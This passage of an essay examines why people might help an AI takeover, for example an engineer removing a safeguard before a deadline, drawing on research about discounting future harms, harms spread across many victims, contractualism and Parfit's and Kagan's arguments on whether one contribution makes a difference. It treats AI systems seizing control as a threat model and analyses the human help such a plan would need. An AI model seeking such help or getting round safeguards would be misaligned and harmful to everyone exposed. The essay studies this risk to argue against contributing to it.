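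Someone whose rate falls like this can change their mind simply because time passes. Suppose k is 0.2 a day. An offer of $110 tomorrow is worth only $92 to this person today, so they take $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because at that distance one extra day hardly matters. An engineer who discounts like this might plan, a month ahead, to keep a safeguard even if it delays a release, and then remove it on the day of the deadline, because the reward for finishing on time is now immediate while a takeover is still years away.

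The evidence that discount rates fall with delay is weaker for long delays. In 2001 Daniel Read had people discount over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month periods within that span. Rates were roughly equal across the three shorter periods, with no sign of a decline, but the three together produced more discounting than the 24 months taken as a whole. People may discount more when they consider a period in pieces. Across many studies, estimated rates also stop falling once studies with delays of a year or less are left out. Steep early discounting may therefore explain why a helper is so eager for a reward today, but we can infer little from it about how they would compare a takeover in 2030 with one in 2040.

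### Trading lives now for lives later

People may not discount future deaths the way they discount future money. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. A typical question described two pollution programmes that cost the same, with enough money for only one. The first would save 100 lives now and the second 200 lives in 25 years. By varying the numbers, the researchers estimated how many lives saved later the median respondent considered equal to one saved now.

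| Delay | Later lives equal to one life now | Implied weight of a later life | Weight at 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 10 years | 3 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 25 years | 6 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 50 years | 11 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 100 years | 44 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The median respondent discounted lives almost as steeply as money. Over five years, the rates were about 17 percent for lives and 20 percent for money. Respondents disagreed widely. Given a choice between saving 100 people today and 7,000 people in a century, 47 percent chose to save the 100. At each delay, about a tenth preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

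Cropper and colleagues also asked people who had always chosen to save lives now to explain why. In the Washington area, 32 percent said that people should live day by day, 31 percent that better technology would save people in the future, and 15 percent that the future was uncertain. Someone who expects better technology to save the later victims may care about them as much as about present victims. The weights in the table therefore probably understate how much people care about later deaths.

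People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (Frederick, 2003) used seven methods to ask people to compare present and future lives. The answers varied with the method, and on many of the questions people showed no preference for those alive now. Answers about money are similarly inconsistent. When Frederick and Read asked what amount in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17 percent a year. When they asked what amount today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies a rate of about 2 percent.

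Delay can also matter less to people who aren't comparing two dates. George Loewenstein asked students what they would pay for a $100 restaurant voucher, and those who could use it immediately offered about the same as those who had to wait six months. But students who expected to use theirs immediately wanted $23 to accept the delay. Surveys that ask people to compare dates may therefore overstate how much delay affects an engineer's decision about one safeguard, because the engineer isn't choosing between an early takeover and a late one.

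### Psychological distance

Construal level theory might explain why a distant harm can seem unreal. Under this theory, people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, meaning far away in time or space, unlikely, or involving people unlike themselves. A wedding guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love when the wedding is a year away, and about what to wear when it is the next day. By the same reasoning, an engineer might think of a takeover as "loss of control" and never picture anyone dying.

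The theory did badly in a large test. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a description of its purpose, which was the more abstract option, and a description of how to do it. On average, they chose the purpose 9.09 times for tomorrow and 9.41 times for next year. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study.

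Neither distance in space nor changing the likelihood of an event from 95 to 5 percent made a detectable difference. Participants described the actions of people unlike themselves less abstractly, which is the opposite of the prediction. That result disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding more flattering.

Defenders of the theory dispute the test. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations and instructions were poor. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that did find an effect of time. Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Calderon and colleagues got nearly the same estimate after excluding people who failed a comprehension check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological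 Theories*, a second commentary, also questions the design and measures, and asks researchers to think about how they revise theories instead of just declaring success or failure. Time may well have a small effect, but basing an account of helpers on it would be unwise.

The replication tested how people think about distant events, not what they do about them. Research on moral judgment gives little reason to expect a large effect on behaviour either. One group of psychologists found that people judged distant wrongs more harshly than near ones, and another found the opposite. Four large follow-up studies, described in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, found no systematic effect of distance in time. In *From Ethics to Empathy*, the marketing researcher Aimee Smith (2024) combined 235 results on charitable and similar appeals, but her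 summaries conflict. In one she reports that distance in time makes appeals more effective, and in another that every significant average favours closeness.

Delay may reduce people's distress at a harm more reliably than it reduces the pain they expect the victim to feel. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno asked 399 people to imagine a jogger called Mary breaking her ankle, either that year or 25 years later. The later injury distressed them slightly less, by 0.23 standard deviations. In a second study, which used a breathing problem instead of a broken ankle and had 672 participants, the difference was 0.28 standard deviations. Participants also expected Mary to feel slightly less pain when the harm was delayed, but that difference was not statistically significant in either study.

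In another of their experiments, people gave less to a charity focused on the future than to a similar one focused on the present. Yet people who had imagined Mary suffering in the future agreed more strongly that future lives matter as much as present ones. Apparently, people can feel less about a later harm and still judge it to be just as important. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) note that there is still little direct evidence on how far into the future people's concern extends.

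### Reasons to give a later harm less weight

Economists deciding how much to spend on the future often use a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who studied the question in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The discount rate r has two parts. The first, δ, is pure time preference, which gives a harm less weight only because it comes later. The second reflects growing wealth. People's consumption grows at rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

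Economists who agree on the formula can still disagree about the rate. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus preferred a δ of 1.5 percent, an η of 2 and a g of about 2 percent, which gives a rate of about 5.5 percent. A loss in 100 years counts for about 25 percent of an equal loss today at Stern's rate and about 0.5 percent at Nordhaus's.

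The wealth term is a good reason to discount money but not deaths. If people in 2040 are twice as rich as people today, losing $100 will hurt them less, but their greater wealth won't make dying any less bad.

A third reason for discounting is that a later harm may never happen. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that something removes a danger, there is only a 74 percent chance that the danger remains after thirty years. Stern justified even his small δ as an allowance for the chance that humanity won't survive. This reasoning is sound, but it is an adjustment for probability, and a helper's one in ten million is already the probability that the act causes a takeover. Discounting it again for uncertainty would count the same doubt twice.

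That leaves pure time preference as the only one of the three that could make a death less bad just because it comes later.

### Whether a later death is less bad

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued against pure time preference in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). At a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Cowen and Parfit also asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Few people would accept that their death mattered less because she lived so long ago.

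Cowen and Parfit think that people who discount for time usually have some other reason in mind, such as uncertainty or growing wealth. Those reasons don't strengthen at a steady rate every year, so it is better to apply each one directly. For example, some economists worry that without pure time preference, people alive now would have to save almost everything for their descendants. Cowen and Parfit answer that nobody has to make such extreme sacrifices, and that we can say so without pretending that later people matter less. The worry also has little bearing on a helper's decision to keep a safeguard in place, which may delay a release but is hardly an extreme sacrifice.

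Andreas Mogensen defends a form of pure time preference in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022). Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. Perhaps each generation may likewise care more about its children than about its remote descendants, and care less about descendants as its ties to them weaken. Mogensen acknowledges limits to this idea but thinks they matter less when the whole world decides together.

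Cowen and Parfit accept that special ties can justify favouring some people when giving out benefits, but deny that this extends to inflicting grave harm. A government may spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but it can't treat deaths from nuclear fallout as less serious because the victims live abroad. This reply is convincing when applied to a helper, who is adding to a danger rather than distributing a benefit. Mogensen's argument also has little force over a decade or two, because most of the people a takeover in 2040 would kill are already alive, including the helper's own children.

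### How much the long future adds

Calculations that include everyone who might have lived later produce enormous totals. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, for example, leads to a billion expected deaths. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that such calculations can greatly overstate the value of reducing one risk, because humanity would still face other risks afterwards.

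In Thorstad's simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of centuries, counting this one, is

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

Removing this century's entire risk therefore gains

r × v/r = v

which is only one century's worth of value. A higher risk gives people more to remove, but it also shortens the future they would be saving, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

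Suppose that the risk is 20 percent a century and that 8 billion people live in each century. Surviving this century then leads to five centuries on average. A helper who adds a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction causes an expected loss of

1/10,000,000 × 5 × 8,000,000,000 = 4,000 lives

which is far below a billion.

The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the risk is high now but could become much lower if humanity learns to manage it. If the risk fell to 0.1 percent per century after this one, surviving this century would give humanity another 1,000 centuries on average, and the expected loss would be 800,000 lives.

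Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall soon and by a great deal, and he doubts that there is good evidence for this. Timing does matter, since the loss would be about 110,000 lives if the risk lasted ten centuries before falling. But someone who gives Ord's more hopeful picture only a 10 percent chance, and otherwise accepts the constant risk, still gets a loss of more than 80,000 lives. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust very large totals, but it doesn't reduce the 800 deaths among people alive now.

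### When a takeover could happen

Forecasts of very capable AI now range from about two years to about fourteen. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel also published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

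These forecasts concern different abilities, and none of them predicts a takeover, which could come later or never. But they give a rough idea of how much delay could matter. The table shows how many deaths today would equal the helper's 800 expected deaths at two discount rates, with delay counted from 2026. The higher rate is Nordhaus's, which favors the helper because much of it reflects growing wealth.

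| Year of takeover | At 3 percent a year | At 5.5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 754 | 719 |
| 2030 | 711 | 646 |
| 2040 | 529 | 378 |
| 2060 | 293 | 130 |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a takeover would have to be more than 226 years away for the 800 deaths to count as less than one. Even at 19 percent a year, roughly the rate that Thaler's participants applied to money over ten years, the 800 deaths would still count as about 70 if the takeover happened in 2040.

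A helper who dismisses a takeover as distant must therefore either doubt that it will happen or be badly wrong about when it could. The mistake may be honest, since earlier in 2026 Patel himself would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, though company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. An engineer who still relies on older forecasts may think of a takeover as a problem for future generations, even though someone who is 30 now will be only 44 in 2040.

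## Harm spread thinly over many victims

A loss can fall on several people in two ways. In a split loss, they divide a fixed total, so each person loses less when there are more of them. If five people split a loss of €10, each loses €2. In a shared harm, every victim suffers the full loss, so the total grows with the number of victims. If five people each lose €10, the total is €50.

Someone who helps an AI takeover raises each person's risk of death by only one in ten million, which makes the 800 expected deaths look like a small loss shared by everyone, though each death would fall entirely on one person. Economists and psychologists have run experiments with both kinds of loss, using small sums of money, to test whether people harm a group more readily than one person.

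### Taking money from sixteen people

*Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* (Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel, 2022) describes an experiment called the Big Robber game, in which 640 students earned money in groups of 32. Half of each group then became robbers, who could anonymously take nothing, a tenth, a third or half of what the other 16 had earned. Taking half yielded about €100, or roughly €6 from each victim.

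Of the 320 robbers, 180 took half, 86 took a third, 47 took a tenth and only seven took nothing. Yet when the same students had €10 to divide with one other person, who had no say in the split, they generally gave some away.

In *Selfish to the Masses*, the researchers explain this by inequality aversion, a dislike of having much more or much less than other people. Suppose that someone has 10 units to divide with one other person and keeps them all. The two of them then have 100 and 0 percent of the money, a gap of 100 percentage points. Now suppose that a robber and 16 victims have 10 units each, and the robber takes half of what the victims have. The robber ends up with 90 of the 170 units and the average victim with 5, so the gap between their shares is

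90/170 − 5/170 = 50 percentage points

The robber gains 80 units instead of 10 and creates only half as much inequality. Someone who dislikes inequality but also likes money might therefore share with one person but rob sixteen.

This explanation works only if people think of inequality in terms of shares. Measured in units, the gap is 10 in the first case and 85 in the second, so someone who disliked that gap would find the robbery much worse. The game also can't show that the number of victims was the cause, because the robbers could gain about ten times as much as in the two-person game. Separating the two effects would have required a game in which robbers could take €100 from one person. Only one of the 16 robbers' decisions in each group took effect, according to the University of Zurich's *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses*, so the robbers may also have felt less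 responsible.

The result holds up well. In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) repeated the game with 119 student robbers, and 68 percent took half, compared with 56 percent in the original. The researchers then let other robbers take up to 100 percent. Students deciding alone took 69 percent on average and finance professionals took 64 percent, a difference that mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and gender.

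Robbers who had to agree on a decision with a partner took about as much as those who decided alone. Many companies require two people to approve important decisions, partly to prevent fraud. Such a rule might do little to protect a safeguard if the two engineers who must approve its removal would both benefit. But the participants in this version had received their money as a gift, and only one robber in 16 was to be paid, so taking the money may have felt less serious than robbing people of their earnings.

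### When every victim pays in full

A series of experiments in Munich varied the number of victims while keeping each victim's loss the same. In *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014), 383 students each decided how many units of a good to provide, from 0 to 10. Each unit benefited a poorer participant, and in some games the decider too, but cost every member of a group of payers the same amount. The group had one, three, six or forty members.

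Deciders provided less when there were three payers than when there was one, so they were more careful with a small group than with an individual. But increasing the number of payers from three to forty made no further difference, even in games where the deciders had nothing to gain.

*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern with up to 32 payers. In one game, each unit the decider provided gave one token to the decider and one to the poorer participant, and cost every payer one token. With more than two payers, each unit therefore took more tokens than it gave. Deciders facing 32 payers still provided 5.6 units on average, which gave the two recipients 11.2 tokens together and cost the payers 179.2.

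These people limited the harm, whereas a selfish decider would have provided all 10 units, but they took little notice of how many people the harm affected. The researchers estimate that about 65 percent of participants ignored group size in at least one kind of game while still caring about other people's payoffs. About a quarter of those who gave most generously to one poor person also took the maximum from a large group.

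The researchers suggest that a decider can imagine being one typical payer but not being all 32. This resembles the earlier suggestion that people pay to save birds according to how they feel about one bird soaked in oil. Barneron, Choshen-Hillel and Yaniv (2021), in *Reaping a benefit at the expense of multiple others*, also think that empathy responds to one person's loss and hardly at all to the number of people who suffer it. If so, people should be more willing to cause a given total loss when more people split it. In their studies, participants did make more selfish choices when a loss was split among more people, and judged other people's selfish choices more leniently.

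The Munich games resemble a takeover more closely than a split loss does, because adding a payer did not reduce anyone else's loss. They suggest that a helper might respond to the risk to one typical person and barely notice that 8 billion people face it. But the largest group had only forty payers, who were certain to lose a few euros if the decision took effect.

### Cheating and lying

Participants in *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) had to lie to profit at someone else's expense, whereas taking money in the games above broke no rule. Students predicted the results of 20 coin tosses and reported how many they got right. Each correct prediction they reported earned them two Israeli shekels, about 50 cents, and cost either one opponent or a group of four some money. Nobody checked the tosses, but honest participants should have averaged 10 correct predictions, so an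 average clearly above 10 was a sign of cheating.

In the first study, participants who faced a group knew only how much the group as a whole would lose. They reported 11.49 correct predictions on average, while those who faced one opponent reported 10.82. In the second study, participants who faced a group also knew how much each member would lose, and they cheated no more than those who faced one person, reporting 12.11 correct predictions compared with 12.32. The third study compared all three conditions:

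| Whom the participant could cheat | Average correct predictions reported out of 20 |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 10.62 |
| Four opponents, with each person's loss stated | 10.84 |
| Four opponents, with only the total loss stated | 11.57 |

Amir and colleagues think that a figure for the group's total loss makes it easy for cheats to tell themselves that each victim will lose very little. In the third study, however, each member of the group lost as much as a single opponent would have.

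These differences are small, and the evidence for some of them is weak. The third study had only 109 participants, and the difference between the two group conditions was not statistically significant. Participants with a single opponent reported 1.5 more correct predictions in the second study than in the first, although they were playing the same game. That gap is larger than any difference between groups and individuals in the studies, so chance may account for much of what the researchers found.

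A larger experiment in Berlin, reported in Angelova and Tolksdorf's *Lying to Individuals versus Lying to Groups*, gave a different result. Each of the 588 participants saw a number from 1 to 10 on a screen, reported a number and earned that many euros. The higher the number they reported, the less money went to the one, two or five receivers. In some conditions each receiver in a group lost as much as a single receiver would have, and in others the group split that loss.

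When there was one receiver, 56 percent of participants reported a higher number than they had seen. When there was a group, between 44 and 47 percent did, even if its members split the loss. But people who lied to a group that split the loss told bigger lies, exaggerating by about €5 on average instead of €4. Multiplying the share of liars by the average lie gives the average loss per participant:

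one receiver: 56% × €4 = about €2.20

group splitting the loss: 44–47% × €5 = about €2.20 to €2.40

Fewer people lied to these groups, but they caused about the same total loss. When five receivers each bore the full loss, participants caused about four times as much harm as with one receiver, because they lied only slightly less often and each lie had five victims.

### Why the results differ

Participants in the Berlin experiment knew exactly how much each receiver would lose. When participants in the coin-toss studies knew this, they didn't cheat groups more than individuals either. The results therefore conflict mainly for cases where people know only the total, which the Berlin experiment didn't test.

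The setting may also matter. The Berlin participants were in a laboratory with the people they might lie to, whereas the coin-toss studies took place online. Angelova and Tolksdorf suggest that lying to several people carries a fixed psychological burden, perhaps because each additional person who sees a suspiciously high number may think badly of the liar. That could explain why two receivers deterred lying about as much as five did. In earlier studies, people lied at least as readily to the alternative victim, often the experimenter's budget or an invented company, as to an individual.

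Robbers didn't have to lie, because the rules openly offered them the money. They could also gain about €100, while the most profitable lie in Berlin was worth €9. It seems that people don't generally prefer to harm groups, but will do so for a large enough gain, and that they are hardly deterred by having more victims.

An engineer who removes a safeguard is more like the robbers than like the Berlin participants. Meeting a deadline or getting a promotion is often worth more than €100, and the engineer doesn't have to lie to anyone's face. Humanity as a whole is also about as abstract a victim as an experimental budget, although it includes the engineer's own family.

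### Feeling safer in a crowd

The engineer would be among the victims too, but the risk to any one person is too small for self-interest to make up for weak concern about strangers. It is roughly the risk of a nine-mile drive, going by Hiller's figure for deaths on American roads. Someone who cares only about their own survival would accept that risk for a very small benefit.

People may also feel safer when many others share a danger. In 1998 the psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi asked Japanese students to imagine situations such as staying in a foreign city during an outbreak of an infectious disease. Students who imagined being there alone rated their risk of catching it highest, those who imagined being in a group of ten rated it lower, and those who imagined a much larger group rated it lowest. Yamaguchi called this the group-diffusion effect. He thought people were misapplying a rule that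 often works, since a traveller in a group is less likely to get lost or robbed.

In later experiments in California, the effect occurred even when people knew the probability. In one, 29 students imagined that they had eaten contaminated food or drunk contaminated water, alone or with 9, 99 or 999 other people. They read that each person exposed had a 1 or 20 percent chance of falling ill, and gave their gut feeling about their own chance. The more people were exposed, the safer the students felt, although the stated probability was the same.

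The researchers doubted that this was a feeling of safety in numbers, because it also happened with good outcomes. Students thought they were less likely to win $50 in a lottery when more people took part, even if the stated chance of winning was the same. The researchers suggested that people paid too much attention to the number exposed and too little to the number affected. The effect disappeared when the researchers stated both numbers, and it reversed when they stated only the number affected, with people feeling less safe as that number grew.

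These experiments used small groups of students and measured gut feelings, not behaviour. An earlier study in the United States found the effect in only two of six scenarios. Still, a helper who thinks of a takeover as a danger to 8 billion people could feel safer than one who sees it as a danger to themselves. Stating the number of people affected might help, but a takeover would affect either nobody or, in the worst case, everybody.

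Sharing a harm may also make it easier to bear. In another experiment, researchers gave participants false feedback about their performance on a task and later admitted the deception. Participants who believed they were the only ones deceived felt worse and judged the deception more immoral than those who knew others had been deceived too. A helper might likewise take some comfort in thinking that everyone would face a takeover together, even though each person killed would lose as much as if they had died alone.

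### Why a takeover is not a split loss

Suppose that the average person has 40 years left to live. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing those years amounts, on average, to losing

40 years × 1/10,000,000 = about 2 minutes

A helper could therefore describe the act as shortening the life of everyone on Earth by two minutes, a loss hardly anyone would complain about. The total is still 32,000 years of life, the same as if 800 people each died 40 years early.

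Describing the harm as a loss of two minutes per person is also misleading, because each person would lose either nothing or, in the worst case, all the years they had left. When a fixed loss is split among more people, each loses less. But if twice as many people were alive, each would still bear a one-in-ten-million risk, and the expected deaths would double to 1,600.

A disaster is usually easier to survive when people outside it can help. After a flood in one town, people from neighbouring towns can rescue survivors and help them rebuild. If a takeover harms everyone at once, nobody is left outside it to help.

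### Whether anyone could complain

The expected-harm formula adds everyone's risks together. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, doesn't allow this. According to contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, contractualists compare each person's objection with every other person's, one at a time. So a million mild headaches can't outweigh a death, because nobody with a headache has as strong an objection as the person who would die.

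Contractualists disagree about how to judge an objection when a harm is only possible. On an ex ante view, its strength depends on a person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. On an ex post view, it depends on what finally happens to people. The difference is clearest in acts that all cause 800 expected deaths:

| Act | Risk of death beforehand | What finally happens |
|---|---|---|
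| Poisoning a village of 800 people | certain for the villagers, none for anyone else | 800 people die |
| Releasing a chemical that separately gives each of 8 billion people a small chance of dying | one in ten million for everyone | about 800 people die |
| Adding slightly to the risk of a takeover that would kill everyone | one in ten million for everyone | almost certainly no extra deaths, but otherwise 8 billion |

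If we judge complaints by the risk each person faces beforehand (ex ante), the villagers have the strongest possible complaint, while nobody has more than a tiny complaint about the chemical or the takeover. Judged by outcomes (ex post), the chemical is much like the poison, because about 800 people will die. If the helper's act leads to a takeover, 8 billion people will have the strongest possible complaint.

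Scanlon originally took an ex post view. Critics, including Elizabeth Ashford and Barbara Fried, objected that it would forbid many useful activities. Air travel, for example, will eventually kill someone on the ground, and that person's objection is stronger than any one passenger's objection to taking the train. Scanlon recognized that his theory might be too confining.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an ex ante view, which avoids this problem. Almost everyone has better prospects in a world with air travel, including most people who live under flight paths, so the risk can be justified to each of them.

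But ex ante contractualism can permit too much. Suppose that the engineer would earn a $1,000 bonus for meeting the deadline, and that each person would pay $1 to avoid a one-in-ten-million risk of death. The engineer has the strongest individual claim, so a simple ex ante test would allow the safeguard to be removed, even though everyone together would pay $8 billion to avoid the risk. The participants in Munich who considered one payer's loss and ignored the number of payers seem to have reasoned similarly. Their reasoning looks like a failure of imagination, but some philosophers defend this way of reasoning on principle.

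The ex ante view also makes it matter whether anyone knows who the victims are. If a blood test could identify the 800 people the chemical will kill, each would have an overwhelming complaint, but without the test the same people would die and nobody would have more than a tiny complaint. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists would find the view's implications very hard to accept and should return to an ex post approach.

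Returning to the ex post approach doesn't solve the problem for a takeover. An ex post contractualist has to decide how to treat harms that will probably never happen. If every possible death counted in full, even crossing a street would be forbidden. The obvious remedy is to weight a complaint by the probability that somebody will suffer the harm. For the chemical, that probability is almost exactly 1, so the complaint keeps its full strength. In a takeover, everyone would die together or not at all, so the probability that somebody dies is one in ten million, the same as each person's own risk. The complaint is then as weak as it was ex ante.

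This result is odd, because the helper's act would be much harder to justify if the same expected number of deaths were spread across many separate accidents. It comes from refusing to add complaints together, so people who take 800 expected deaths seriously have a reason to doubt that refusal, at least for harms on this scale.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts complaints according to objective risk rather than the risk a person's evidence suggests. Whether an AI system would seize control if the engineer removed the safeguard may already depend on facts about the system that nobody has discovered. If so, everyone has a powerful complaint if the system would seize control, because the objective risk is close to certainty, and nobody has any complaint if it wouldn't. The figure of one in ten million would then describe only the engineer's ignorance,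 so it couldn't show that everyone's complaint is weak. But the engineer still has to act without knowing whether the system would seize control.

### Consent and who benefits

A surgeon may impose a far greater risk than one in ten million on a patient who has agreed to an operation. The 8 billion people exposed to a slightly higher risk of a takeover have not been asked to agree to it and cannot opt out. Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because a single person could then veto air travel. The helper could argue, perhaps correctly, that most people would accept the risk for a couple of dollars, but that justifies the act less convincingly than actually paying them would.

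It therefore matters who benefits. People under a flight path can usually travel by plane too, or at least buy goods that came by air. If the engineer removes a safeguard to earn a bonus, the engineer gains and everyone else only bears the risk. An engineer working on a system that will cure diseases has a better argument, because getting the system a week earlier might be worth more than $1 to the average person. But only the benefit of that extra week counts, since people would get the system's other benefits with the safeguard in place. The benefit would also have to reach the people who bear the risk, many of whom may never use the system.

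Compensation can sometimes make up for an unequal exchange. An airline can pay the family of someone killed by a falling plane, and many people think it must. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view has trouble explaining why compensation would be owed, since the risk was justifiable to the victim beforehand. After a takeover that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. If people survived under AI systems they couldn't remove, the helper could not give the survivors back what they had lost.

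Contractualists can also reply that they judge principles rather than single acts. A principle that let one engineer add a tiny risk for a small gain would let everyone in a similar position do the same, and each person would then bear all of those risks combined. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) uses a contractualist approach to argue that people should avoid acts that are likely, together with other people's acts, to cause serious harm soon, when holding back could help prevent that harm.

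## Whether one contribution among many makes a difference

Someone can take the danger of a takeover seriously and still help with one because they think their own part changes nothing. Julia Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) describes the general problem. If enough people chose differently, they could prevent a serious harm, but no single choice seems to affect it, so it's hard to see the point of choosing differently. Philosophers often call this the inefficacy problem, and they mostly discuss it using examples of voting, driving and buying supermarket chicken.

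People who say that their part changes nothing may mean that their share of the harm is small, that nobody could notice it, that the result would be the same without them, or that someone else would take their place. Each claim depends on different facts.

### Dividing a harm into equal shares

Suppose 10,000 people together bring about a takeover that kills 8 billion. Dividing the deaths equally makes each person responsible for 800,000, so even by this method nobody's part is small. But the method is wrong, as Parfit shows with two rescue examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

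In one thought experiment, a hundred miners are trapped underground, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or single-handedly save ten other people elsewhere. If all five go and share the credit equally, each saves 20 people, so it seems the fifth should join. But then the ten others die needlessly, because the other four would have saved the miners anyway.

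In the other case, a hundred people will die unless four people reach the platform, and only four can. One of the four could save 50 people elsewhere instead. Leaving would let the hundred die in order to save 50, but it looks better than staying if we count only that person's share of the rescue, which is 25 lives.

Parfit concludes that we should compare what would happen if a person acted with what would happen if they didn't. By that test, each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, although together they save only a hundred. The test applies to harm as well. If a takeover needs exactly 4,000 helpers and gets exactly 4,000, any one of them could have saved everybody by refusing.

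Shares can still be useful for dividing compensation afterwards. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan case over the drug diethylstilbestrol, in which nobody could trace each victim's injury to a particular manufacturer. The court made every manufacturer pay according to its share of the market. That may be a fair way to divide compensation, but it doesn't help a manufacturer decide whether to sell the drug.

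### The harmless torturers

A helper might say instead that nobody could notice their part. Parfit tested this with a story about a thousand torturers. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once.

old method: 1 victim × 1,000 turns = 1,000 turns per torturer

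new method: 1,000 victims × 1 turn = 1,000 turns per torturer

The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no single torturer now makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as they did under the old method.

One of Parfit's arguments is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If it couldn't, one turn of the torturer's switch would leave the pain no worse, a second turn would leave it no worse than the first did, and so on, until a thousand turns left the victim no worse off than none. Parfit knew that not everyone would accept that pain can worsen imperceptibly. He imagined a day when only one torturer comes to work, finds the victims already in pain from natural causes, and presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he preferred to rest his case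 on what the torturers do together.

If a helper adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death for everyone alive, no victim could notice the added risk, but any resulting deaths would be noticeable. Parfit allowed that an imperceptible benefit might be no benefit, but he thought nobody could plausibly say that a very small chance is no chance.

Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit's conclusion but thinks he should have talked about risk from the start, since most acts might or might not cause harm. Judging acts by the risk they add also makes it harder to avoid responsibility. She describes governments and companies whose acts do harm only in combination with other acts, and who say that those other acts never happened or were unlikely. American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. By her account, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because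 claimants struggled to prove that all the exposures needed to cause their injuries had taken place.

### Kagan's threshold argument

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that if enough acts of some kind together cause harm, at least one of them must make a difference. Since people rarely know which one, he says, each person should take into account the chance that it is theirs.

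His main example is a shopper who thinks that chickens on factory farms suffer more than people enjoy eating them. The butcher doesn't react to every sale, but orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. Most purchases therefore change nothing, while a few lead to 25 more chickens. For a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold, the expected effect is

1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

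If the crate holds T chickens, the shopper has a 1 in T chance of adding T chickens, so the expected increase is one chicken whatever the size of the crate.

Kagan points out that when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, every customer makes a difference, not just the 25th, and that otherwise none does. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, but would have ordered only one if any of the 50 had stayed away. If 67 people buy one, the butcher also orders two crates, and no customer could have changed that alone. With no information about the total, the chance that it is an exact multiple of 25 is again 1 in 25.

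The same reasoning works for a takeover. Suppose that an AI system's plan will succeed if enough people help, and that it needs some number of helpers from 1 to 10,000, with every number equally likely. If 3,000 other people help, one more is decisive only if the plan needs exactly 3,001. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000, and it would be the same with 12 other helpers. If success kills all 8 billion people, one more helper adds

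1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths

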